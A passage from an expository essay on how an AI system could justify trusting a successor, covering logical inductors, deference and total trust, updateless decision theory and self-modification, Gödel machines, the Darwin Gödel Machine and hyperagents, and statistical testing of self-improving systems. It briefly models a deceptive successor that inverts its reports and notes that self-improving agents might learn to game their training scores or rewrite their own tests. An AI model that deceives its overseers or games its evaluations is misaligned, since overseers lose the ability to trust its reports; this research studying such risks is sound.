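so q is about 0.092. Now set the threshold p at 0.95 and the margin δ at 0.01. Ind equals 1 if the later figure is 0.99, and 0 if it is 0.01. The self-trust theorem then gives the event "φ is true and the later figure is 0.99" a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.092, or about 0.087. Dividing by 0.092 shows that, given a later probability above 0.95, the current self considers φ at least 95 per cent likely. A related theorem gives the exact value in this case, 99 per cent.

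The inductor can reach this conclusion without knowing the digit or seeing the calculation. It does not have to prove that its later conclusions are true, so it can rely on its later reasoning in the general way that Vingean reflection requires. It also remains 90 per cent confident that the digit is not a 7.

### Why the threshold has to be soft

A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Let S be the sentence "on day m, the probability of S will be below 0.5". If we learn that the probability on day m is at least 0.5, then S is false, so its probability given this information should be 0. A theorem with a sharp threshold at 0.5 would require it to be at least 0.5.

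Garrabrant and colleagues show that on day m the inductor gives such a sentence a probability so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.5 it will fall on. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you become confident that you will, you have a reason to doubt the claim, and if you become confident that you won't, you have a reason to believe it, so your estimate is pushed towards 80 per cent.

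The soft threshold gives almost no weight to a later probability that barely exceeds p. The inductor can therefore trust its later self about ordinary questions while expecting it to be wrong about S in a precisely described case. It assigns S a probability near 0 if it assumes that the later probability is exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 if it assumes only that the later probability is very close to 0.5.

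### Confidence in consistency without a proof

None of this contradicts Gödel's second theorem, which is about proof. An inductor based on PA comes to trust PA in a limited sense. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA cannot prove a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows.

A predecessor that relies on proof needs a very long certificate before it can accept a successor's trillion-symbol proofs. An inductor can become confident, without any certificate, that no contradiction of a trillion symbols exists. It can do the same for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories stronger than its own, so an inductor based on PA can come to trust ZFC.

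This confidence extends to conclusions that a finite computation could refute, as it does in Fallenstein's sequence of theories. Suppose the successor uses ZFC to prove that a grid controller will never overload a line. An inductor that considers a contradiction of bounded length in ZFC very unlikely should also doubt that the controller will overload a line early enough for a simulation of similar size to detect it.

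A logical inductor learns to recognise inconsistent theories as well as consistent ones. If an efficient program generates a series of inconsistent theories, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even when the shortest contradictions are far too long to find. An algorithm that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would do equally well on consistent theories, but it might trust an inconsistent one for a very long time.

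By contrast, PA neither proves nor refutes the unrestricted claim "PA is consistent", and the inductor's probability for any such statement approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. To see why the limit cannot be 0, suppose a trader has $1 and buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price approached 0, the trader would collect infinitely many shares for a total of at most $1. No published theorem would ever rule out the shares being worth $1 each, so the trader would exploit the market.

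A predecessor considering a successor with an additional axiom faces a similar limit. It can explore the axiom's consequences by calculating its probabilities given the axiom, which form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. But if its own theory leaves the axiom undecided, its probability for the axiom never approaches certainty, whether the axiom is true or false. The guaranteed minimum for that probability depends on the length of the shortest program that writes the axiom down, not on whether the axiom is true.

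### How far the guarantees reach

The theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows but give no useful bound on how long convergence takes. We could set every probability to 0 on day 23, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days never gives a trader unlimited profit. A predecessor deciding on a handover today therefore cannot infer from the criterion that today's probabilities are reasonable.

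The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. It must simulate a growing collection of traders and find prices for all their orders, and it cannot focus on the statements that matter for a decision. Other algorithms might satisfy the criterion more efficiently, but the criterion itself does not specify what an agent should think about.

One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements was that an agent be able to generalise from separate cases. An inductor cannot meet a natural probabilistic version of this requirement, in which the probability of "every number has this property" approaches 1 as the inductor confirms more and more cases of a true generalisation. No computable method can guarantee this and still have coherent probabilities in the limit. An inductor can therefore be nearly certain that a system will not fail within any given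 time, but remain unsure that it will never fail.

For a predecessor, however, the most important restriction is that Pₙ and Pₘ come from the same algorithm, which receives theorems from the same source. The later self differs only in having run for longer. The self-trust theorem therefore explains well why a reasoner might rely on its own future thinking, but trusting a different inductor requires a separate argument. A neural network trained by some other process is even further from what the theorem covers. The theorem also applies only to beliefs, not goals.

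### Estimators that weigh arguments

A logical inductor learns from the record of which statements turned out to be theorems. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed another approach, the heuristic estimator, in their 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The estimator would take a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it, which need not be proofs, and return a best guess at its value. Each further argument could change the guess.

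Prime numbers provide an example. About 1 in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If we assume that whether n is prime is independent of whether n + 2 is prime, both are prime in about 1 in 190 cases. But if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate to about 1 in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 127. None of these arguments proves anything about a particular pair of numbers, and a single argument can make the estimate worse. The true figure is about 1 in 145, so the argument about odd numbers overshoots, and the one about divisibility by 3 corrects most of the error.

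The 2022 paper raises the possibility that such an estimator could trust itself where a proof system cannot. The estimator would not need its own reflection schema; it could estimate that φ is 95 per cent likely in cases where it would reach that figure after considering more arguments. Nobody had constructed such an algorithm, and the paper does not prove that any estimator has this property.

Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues developed the idea in 2024 in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They argue that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. If the arguments it had already considered showed that its estimate was too low, it should have raised the estimate. One of their proposed conditions closely resembles expected future expectations. When an estimator has considered only some of the arguments, its estimate of the answer it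 would give after considering all of them should equal its current answer.

It is often hard to tell whether an estimator meets these conditions. The 2024 paper therefore also considers a simpler standard, accuracy, which roughly requires the estimator's errors to average to zero over a specified collection of problems. The paper finds barriers to building an estimator that meets even this standard for two kinds of estimation problem.

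## Letting the successor decide

A logical inductor can rely on its own later probabilities, but in most handovers the successor is a separate system with its own way of reasoning, and the predecessor wants it to act, not just report what it believes. Useful predictions don't by themselves justify handing over control, just as a grid operator can find a forecaster's figures useful and still have good reason not to let the forecaster run the grid.

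### Adopting another reasoner's probabilities

Philosophers say that one reasoner defers to another when it lets the other's opinions determine its own. The other reasoner, or "expert", need not be a person. *Deference Done Right* counts objective chances and a reasoner's own future credences among the experts, along with highly rational agents. (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability.)

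Bas van Fraassen proposed the best-known rule, the reflection principle, in 1984. It concerned a person's own future credences, but the same formula can describe a successor:

P(h | the successor's credence in h is r) = r

If a predecessor learned that its successor was 90 per cent confident of h, it would become 90 per cent confident of h too, without hearing any reasons.

The rule fails when the later opinion is worse than the earlier one. In an example by William Talbott, someone who has just eaten spaghetti knows that in a year they will have forgotten this dinner. They will then estimate the probability that they ate spaghetti tonight from how often they generally ate it, perhaps 10 per cent of evenings, but this is no reason to doubt it now. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone about to take it should not believe beforehand that they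 will be able to fly. A successor could have similar defects if it lost some of its predecessor's records, or if its training damaged its judgement.

The reflection principle can fail even for a successor that knows more. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) studies "modest" experts, which are uncertain about their own probabilities. Suppose the predecessor considers two situations, A and B, equally likely. In A, the successor assigns A a probability of 90 per cent, and in B it assigns B a probability of 80 per cent. The successor is therefore closer to the truth than the predecessor in both situations. But if the predecessor learns that the successor assigns A 90 per cent, it can infer that it is in A, so it should be certain of A rather than 90 per cent confident. The successor cannot make this inference because it doesn't know exactly what its own probabilities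 are.

A common repair is to have the predecessor adopt the opinions the successor would have if it learned its own probabilities. Dorst and colleagues show that this test is too weak. Suppose there are two possible situations, and in each the successor is 80 per cent confident that it is in the other one. If it learned its own probabilities, it would know which situation it was in, so it passes the test. But it would lose every bet on the situation it considers more likely. Dorst and colleagues therefore propose judging an expert by the decisions its opinions would lead to.

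### The value of deferring in one decision

Suppose the predecessor can choose between a safe act that yields 6 and a risky act that yields 10 if h is true and 0 otherwise. If it manages a power grid, h might be that a new power line will carry the evening load. The predecessor's credence in h is 0.5, so the risky act has an expected value of 5. Acting alone, the predecessor takes the safe act and gets 6.

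The successor will study the line and report a credence of 0.9 or 0.1, and the predecessor considers the two reports equally likely. If the successor reports 0.9, it would take the risky act, which it would value at 9, and if it reports 0.1, it would take the safe act. Before it sees the report, the predecessor has to decide whether to let the successor choose.

If the successor is calibrated, h is true in 90 per cent of the cases where it reports 0.9. Deferring is then worth

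½ × 9 + ½ × 6 = 7.5

which is better than 6. But if h is in fact only 50 per cent likely after a report of 0.9, deferring is worth

½ × 5 + ½ × 6 = 5.5

and the predecessor does better alone. The successor makes the same reports with the same confidence in both cases, so the reports themselves cannot show which case the predecessor is in.

More generally, if h has probability q after a report of 0.9, deferring is worth 5q + 3, which exceeds the safe act's payoff of 6 when q is above 0.6. A successor with q = 0.7 is badly overconfident, but deferring to it is still worth 6.5. Whether deferring is better depends on the payoffs. If the safe act paid 8, the same successor would still choose the risky act after reporting 0.9, and deferring would be worth 7.5, less than the 8 the predecessor could get by choosing the safe act itself.

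The predecessor may not know whether the successor is calibrated. Suppose it assigns probability τ to the successor being calibrated, and otherwise expects reports unrelated to h. Deferring is then worth 7.5τ + 5.5(1 − τ), so the predecessor should expect to do better by deferring when τ is above 25 per cent. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models a reasoner in this position, whose belief after a report is a weighted average of what it would believe under each theory of the report's source. The weight on the trusting theory rises only if the report was more likely under that theory than under the alternatives. Here a report of 0.9 is equally likely under both theories, so the predecessor learns nothing about the successor's reliability until it finds out whether h was true.

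A deceptive successor is more dangerous than a useless one. Suppose the successor is honest with probability α, and otherwise reports 0.9 when it believes 0.1 and 0.1 when it believes 0.9. If the predecessor acts on a false report of 0.9, it takes the risky act when h has only a 10 per cent chance, so following a dishonest successor has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 6 = 3.5. Following the reports is now better than ignoring them only if α is above 62.5 per cent.

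*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) derives thresholds of this kind for an adviser who tells the truth with a known probability and may otherwise send any message. It also derives the rule that does best in the worst case. Under this rule, the agent takes the advice at face value if the resulting belief stays within a range called the trust region. If the advice would push its belief outside that range, the agent acts as if the belief were at the edge.

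### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues define a condition that covers every decision at once. The predecessor totally trusts the successor if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the successor's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is the predecessor's own expected value. On learning that the successor's estimate is high, the predecessor's estimate must be high too, but the two need not be equal. An underconfident successor can meet this condition for a particular statement. If h is true 97 per cent of the time after a report of 0.9, and 3 per cent of the time after a report of 0.1, the predecessor should not adopt either figure, but it should be willing to let the successor decide any bet on h.

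Some overconfidence is also acceptable. *Local Trust* describes an expert, Alice, who is overconfident when she reports 75 per cent but would still make better decisions about the question than someone choosing without her, whatever the payoffs. The condition averages over all reports of at least t, so higher reports can make up for an overconfident report of 75 per cent if they are accurate enough.

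The central theorem of Dorst and colleagues implies that a predecessor totally trusts a successor that shares its goals if and only if, in every decision problem, letting the successor choose is worth at least as much as any option the predecessor could pick itself.

Suppose there are only two options, A and B, and let X be the payoff of A minus the payoff of B. The successor chooses A when its estimate of X is positive. By total trust, the predecessor also expects A to be at least as good in those cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. Deferring is therefore at least as good as always taking A or always taking B.

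Conversely, suppose total trust fails, so for some X the predecessor expects less than t when the successor's estimate is at least t. Let the choice be between X and an option with a fixed value just below t. The successor chooses X in exactly the cases where the predecessor would expect more from the fixed option, so the predecessor does better by choosing the fixed option than by letting the successor decide. In the power line example, a safe act worth 8 revealed the successor's overconfidence in this way.

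The condition has to cover every quantity, because trusting the successor about every statement is not enough. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible states of the world, to which the predecessor assigns probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 per cent. On learning that the successor is confident of a statement, the predecessor becomes at least as confident of it, even under further assumptions. One gamble pays 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. It has a positive expected value under every set of probabilities the successor might have, so the successor is sure to accept it, even though the predecessor expects it to lose 0.26.

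The predecessor totally trusts the successor's estimate of X exactly when it expects that estimate to be more accurate than its own on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if every reasoner expects its own estimate to score better than any other particular number. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this result to measures that cover all quantities together. A better expected score on one measure is not enough, since Dorst and colleagues give a case in which a reasoner expects an expert to have a lower squared error on every quantity but still should not totally trust it.

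Few successors would deserve total trust about everything, since the predecessor often knows something they do not, such as which sensor on the grid is faulty. Dorst and colleagues point out that people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat an AI system's judgement as part of their total evidence, not as a replacement for their other reasons. It argues that letting AI replace those reasons is especially risky because AI systems are opaque and may fail without any sign.

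### Different goals and wider options

The link between total trust and delegation depends on the predecessor and successor sharing goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and proves that a predecessor willing to delegate every decision must agree almost perfectly with its successor. If the predecessor would prefer act a to act b once it knew the successor's beliefs and goals, the successor must also prefer a to b. The proof assumes that the successor knows its own beliefs and goals, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough.

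Delegating a single decision is less demanding. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that pays −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob, who might decide for her, first learns one of the two amounts not in the box. If Bob had Alice's goals, he would leave the box closed only after ruling out 8, and letting him decide would be worth about 2.33.

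Bob's goals differ from Alice's, however. When the box is opened, he gets either 4 units more than Alice or 3 units less, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens the box when Alice would want it closed and sometimes leaves it closed when she would want it open. Letting him decide is worth only about 1.92 to Alice, so she should choose for herself. If he instead got half a unit more or one unit less than Alice, the difference would do no harm, because he would make the same choices as someone with her goals.

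A successor may also have options that its predecessor lacks. In another example, Alice can open any of three boxes, and a random one is worth about 0.67 to her if she decides well. Bob reasons exactly as Alice does but can also open two better boxes, which raises the average to 1.9. Alice would still gain if Bob kept a fee of 1. But Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the extra options could also be much worse than any of Alice's.

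### When someone predicts the successor's choice

All these calculations assume that the payoff depends only on the agent's act and the state of the world. This assumption fails when someone predicts the agent's decisions and responds to them, as in counterfactual mugging, a standard example that Demski and colleagues discuss. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

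Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10, so an agent that acts on its latest information refuses. The agent's earlier self would therefore like to modify its later self, even though the two share the same goals and the earlier self fully accepts the later one's belief that the coin landed heads. The theorem of Dorst and colleagues does not apply here, because the payoff after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads.

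In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), under which the agent pays. Other theories evaluate actions with probabilities that change as the agent learns. UDT always maximises expected utility according to the original probabilities, as the LessWrong forum post *Open-Minded Updatelessness* explains. A UDT agent therefore does what its earlier self would have wanted to commit to, and should have no reason to bind its later self.

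Demski and colleagues formalize this idea in three theorems. They define trusting another agent as having no wish to modify it. A policy assigns an action to every observation. In UDT 1.1, the agent selects a whole policy, the one with the highest expected utility. In UDT 1.0, it selects only the action for its current observation and remains uncertain about its other choices.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, loses its memory of the press, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. A UDT 1.0 agent presses red if it thinks its other press has less than a one-third chance of being green. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses both presses together and presses green twice.

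Theorem 1 shows that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, given one assumption called Policy Fairness. Under this assumption, the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour after any self-modifications have taken effect. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it. For example, instead of resoldering its circuits, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as if it had. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one enormous calculation settles everything in advance and leaves no later decision to trust.

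Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0 and adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. If a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's actual policy, then each of its actions, considered separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action. This excludes traps like the two buttons. It follows that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, then by Policy Fairness the counterpart policy without self-modification would be equally good, and by Policy Coordination that policy's action for the same observation would look at least as good as the self-modifying one, contradicting the strict preference. But the agent now trusts itself mainly because the theorem assumes that it has good reason to, and Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable.

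### Trusting a choice before knowing what it will be

Theorem 3 comes closer to Vingean reflection. Imagine a grid controller that acts at noon and again in the evening. One of its noon actions, m, rewires the controller so that it will start a reserve generator in the evening, whatever it would otherwise have chosen. The theorem has five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is not another self-modification.
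- Fine-Grained Fairness: m is worth exactly as much as a lookalike action that changes nothing, given that the controller would start the generator in the evening anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the controller can compare pairs of noon and evening actions. If all it knows about the evening is that it will take the action from the best pair, it must expect at least as much as if it knew which action that was.
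- Action Coordination: the controller is certain that the evening action with the highest expected utility on its own is also the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the controller is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

V(x, y) is the expected utility of taking action x at noon and y in the evening, and V(x) is the expected utility when only the noon action is specified. The action m′ is the lookalike of m, and g is starting the generator. In each maximum below, x ranges over the noon actions that leave the controller unmodified, and y ranges over all evening actions.

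1. V(m) = V(m′, g), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(m′, g) ≤ max V(x, g) over all x, because m′ is one of the possible values of x.
3. max V(x, g) over all x ≤ max V(x, y) over all x and y, because g is one of the possible values of y.
4. max V(x, y) over all x and y ≤ max V(x, "the evening action in the best pair") over all x, by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. This equals max V(x, "the evening action that UDT 1.0 selects") over all x, by Action Coordination.
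6. This equals max V(x) over all x, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

So m is worth no more than the best noon action that leaves the controller unchanged, and the controller has no reason to rewire itself. It concludes this without predicting its evening action, because lines 5 and 6 refer only to the procedure that will choose that action.

Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the controller assigns a value of 7 to setting the generator in advance, but only 6 to leaving the choice open, because its evening self will have to compare thousands of settings and may choose badly. The controller would then rewire itself, and the assumption simply excludes this case. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They think it almost violates the principle that an agent cannot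 foresee a smarter agent's actions.

The assumption has some appeal because the evening self can also start the generator, and will do something else only if it rates that action higher. But a reasoner with limited computing time can overrate an action. Finding out whether a successor's apparent improvements are real is a large part of the predecessor's problem, so a theorem that assumes they are real offers limited help.

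The controller also has to form expectations about its own expectations. The logic of Christiano and colleagues allows this without contradiction, but no program can compute it. The evening self also evaluates its actions with the same original probabilities as the noon self, so the theorem does not cover a successor that judges better because it has better beliefs.

Limited Self-Modification excludes most of the changes that developers care about. Demski and colleagues expect a weaker restriction to be enough, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time. Changes that are safe separately may also conflict through shared memory or permissions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists an open problem of determining when requirements that each update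 satisfies will still hold after a combination of updates, including revisions to the updating process itself.

The theorems in *Understanding Trust* assume that self-modifications are a separate class of actions that always work. A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), relaxes this unrealistic assumption by having the agent consider that any action might disrupt its own computation. For example, starting a generator might cause a surge that damages the controller. Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement.

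### Trust between two reasoners that learn

A more realistic theorem would need agents that cannot work out all the consequences of their beliefs. Reflective oracles, discussed earlier with the procrastination paradox, let agents reason about themselves but do not limit them in this way. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) explains that a program with such an oracle can predict the output of any other program, so it never has to trust an agent whose actions it cannot foresee.

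Logical inductors have no such foresight, but proving that they tile has been difficult. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists two 2018 attempts by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard* and *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. In 2024 Demski reported only a limited result for decisions based on logical induction and credited it to Sam Eisenstat.

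Combining logical induction with UDT creates a problem because a UDT agent acts on its original probabilities, and an inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use its later calculations whenever this is advantageous, and they illustrate the idea with a variant of counterfactual mugging. In this variant, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should learn from them and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay, as with a fair coin.

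What counts as an observation is harder to specify when an agent learns only by thinking. One option is to treat the agent's complete list of current probabilities as its observation. But a statement describing the whole list is far longer than any statement the inductor has assigned a probability to so far. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that also gives consistent probabilities to these long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would yield a tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

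Demski has since changed direction twice. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, he writes that he has lost interest in tiling based on Löb's theorem, because results based on probability seem strong enough and require solutions that are less suspicious. In a project description for MATS, a research mentoring programme, he now gives less priority to perfecting UDT and studies agents that update on what they learn, which is somewhat closer to what happens at leading AI companies. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

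The market behind logical induction suggests a partial answer to this question, which the self-trust theorem does not address. Suppose the human inductor can see the AI inductor's probabilities, and these are reliably better for some class of claims that people eventually settle. A trader in the human market could then profit by copying the AI inductor's probabilities until the human inductor's prices caught up. The human inductor should therefore learn to defer to the AI inductor on such claims.

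Copying the AI inductor earns nothing on claims that are never settled, which may include many philosophical claims. If a claim is settled only after the handover, the earnings come too late to affect that decision. The criterion for a logical inductor also permits any finite number of errors, so the human inductor could satisfy it and still make one disastrous decision to hand over control.

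## Replacing proof with tests of the successor

Developers of self-improving AI systems usually run a new version on a set of tasks and favour it if it scores well. They rarely ask for a proof that it is good. The best-known system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, is named after the Gödel machine, a design that required proof.

### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is better than leaving the code alone. Until it finds such a proof, it keeps running its initial program.

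The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, which might produce a better rewrite a minute later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem therefore implies that the machine never accepts a small improvement at the expense of a larger one. A participant in *AI reflection problem*, an online discussion of the design, infers that the first rewrite would probably look like a jump straight to the best program.

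It is unclear whether the machine would ever get that far. The discussion gives an easy case in which a lever delivers the maximum reward. The machine can prove that no program does better than one that always presses the lever, so it turns itself into that program. The new program proves nothing, so the machine does not have to trust another reasoner. But Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that the machine faces the Löbian obstacle if the best rewrite is another proof-searching machine with the same axioms.

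Another suggestion in the discussion is to divide the machine into a fixed part that searches for proofs and a replaceable part that acts. The fixed part could approve many simple speed-ups of the acting part without reasoning about its own soundness. But the fixed part could never improve itself, and the acting part might still wreck the hardware they both run on.

A gate that accepts only proved improvements must also reject some real ones. Moser and colleagues show this for their crude measure of quality, under which a new program is an improvement if it outputs 1 and the old one never does. A computer can list every pair of programs for which a given theory proves this. But no computer can list all the programs that never output 1, so the gate rejects infinitely many real improvements.

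*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) raises a more practical difficulty. A Gödel machine can handle uncertainty by reasoning about a probabilistic model, but both the model and the proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system.

### Keeping what scores well

The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe how it works and extend it. The starting point is a coding agent, a program that calls a language model and can run commands and edit files. The language model itself never changes. The system then repeats a loop:

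1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, at random but with a preference for agents that have high scores and few working offspring.
2. The parent writes a modified version of its own code.
3. The system tries the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on fifty more if it does well enough.
4. If the new agent works, it joins the archive.

An agent that scores below its parent can still enter the archive, because a later improvement may start from it. After 80 rounds, the machine's score on the training tasks had risen from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks outside the training set, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

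In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten procedure analyzes past results and generates instructions for changing the agent. This works for programming because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. Learning to write better poetry would not improve an agent's ability to edit itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore put the procedure inside the program that the agent can edit, and call the result a hyperagent.

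They tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
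| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 overstates the progress in judging papers, because the starting agent scored 0 for answering in the wrong format and part of the gain came from learning the right one. The lead over the machine adapted by hand is also not statistically significant.

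The evidence is stronger that the hyperagents became better at improving agents. Some wrote tools for tracking scores and kept notes on which changes had failed. Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics solutions, and froze the improvement procedure. In 50 rounds the transferred hyperagents raised the score from 0 to 0.630, while the original starting agent usually made no gain. Transferring only the part that writes modifications gave almost the same gain, 0.620. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

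In these experiments the agents could not change how the system scored them. They could still learn to exploit weaknesses in the scoring, and Zhang and colleagues list this as a risk. Hiding the final test tasks prevents an agent from copying the answers but not from gaming the training score.

One documented failure shows how heavily a test result can depend on the choice of cases. A paper reviewer came to accept 99 per cent of submissions, and its accuracy fell to 49 per cent, about the same as guessing. The system detected the imbalance, and a correction raised the accuracy to 63 per cent. If nine in ten of the test papers had been accepted papers, the uncorrected reviewer would have scored about 90 per cent.

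### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a successor passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.1 per cent this is just under 5 per cent, so a successor with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent or more would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. In this sense the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. For n clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is about 3/n. Wu and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives a limit of about 0.19 per cent for 2,000 simulated runs without an error.

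Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted this kind of inference in a 2013 conversation about research strategy (MIRI, 2014). After 1,000 clean draws from a barrel whose contents never change, he would put the chance of failure on the next draw below 1 in 1,000. The 3/n rule gives a higher figure, 0.3 per cent, because it is the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible after those draws, whereas Yudkowsky was estimating the chance of failure on the next one. If every failure rate were equally likely beforehand, that chance would be 1 in 1,002.

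A failure limit of 0.1 per cent would be too weak for an electricity grid controller that makes a thousand decisions a second, because it allows an average of one failure every second. Testers would need about three billion trials without a failure to support a limit of one in a billion.

The calculation also assumes that the tester chose the successor before seeing the results. If a developer tests 100 worthless variants and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, about five will pass.

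### Cases the predecessor could not write

Yudkowsky's main objection to relying on tests was that 10,000 simulated trials and one real use are not samples from the same distribution. In the conversation this is called context change, and it is hard to avoid when the successor is more capable. A predecessor can write only the test cases it can think of, and for many of them it must also know what a good answer looks like.

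The successor's own decisions then determine which situations arise. Suppose a grid controller discovers a way to balance demand by trading power with three neighbouring networks at once. If it uses this method, the grid will enter states that no earlier controller would have produced. The predecessor could not have included these states in the test because it could not predict the method. The 3,000 trials remain good evidence about the old situations, but the 0.1 per cent limit does not apply to the new ones.

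Jacob Steinhardt, who took part in the conversation, doubted that the danger took this form. He argued that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked the last 10,000 times would perform badly long before it became dangerous. A capable system would need to be robust like the human brain, in which no single part makes the decisions. Yudkowsky replied that brains also break down outside the conditions they evolved in, and that people cannot edit their own code. An error in a system's rewrite of its own code could permanently change its goals.

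Yudkowsky was willing to include a well-understood learned vision system in a larger design, because it only supplies information, but not learned rules for self-modification. He did not think testing could justify even 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligent system, but gave no calculation for that figure.

The hyperagents provide a little evidence on both sides. During training they designed rewards for walking forward. In the final test they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, and they nearly always designed rewards that made it jump, which the walking task had not required. But the same hyperagents scored 0 when first tested on the mathematics-grading task. People chose all these tasks, so the results are weak evidence about situations that people could not have thought of.

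### Error budgets for repeated updates

A self-improving system may test thousands of updates. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing an update that is no better, mistakes will accumulate. Wu and colleagues give the whole series a fixed error budget, δ, and spend part of it on each test. One possible rule allows the kth test an error probability of

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 5 per cent, the limit on the probability of accepting an update that is no improvement is 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.045 per cent for the tenth. The probability of ever accepting such an update is at most the sum of these limits, which never exceeds 5 per cent however many tests there are.

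Each test can work like a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and repeatedly stakes part of it on the new version beating the old one on a fresh task. If the new version is no better on average, the bets are not expected to make money, so the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. When αₖ is 2.5 per cent, the tester can therefore stop and accept the new version as soon as the total reaches $40.

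Wu and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier that proposed changes to its own training. They compared the old and new versions on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, this time using a standard test with a fixed sample size. Only the new version was right on 3,941 draws, and only the old one was right on 954, so the system adopted the change. The next candidate had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but on fresh draws it won 401 times and lost 405 times, so the system rejected it.

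In a larger experiment, a program chose settings for a numerical calculation. When changes needed to pass only a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement. With the shared error budget, no runs did, but this required about nine times as many evaluations. Applying a 5 per cent test to each update separately also produced no errors, so the experiment is evidence for careful testing but not for the shared budget.

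The guarantee holds only while the task distribution and the measure of quality stay the same. The system must also be unable to rewrite the test, the data or the record of the budget. This arrangement resembles the divided Gödel machine, which has a fixed gate and a changeable part that acts. Replacing the gate would require some other argument for the new one.

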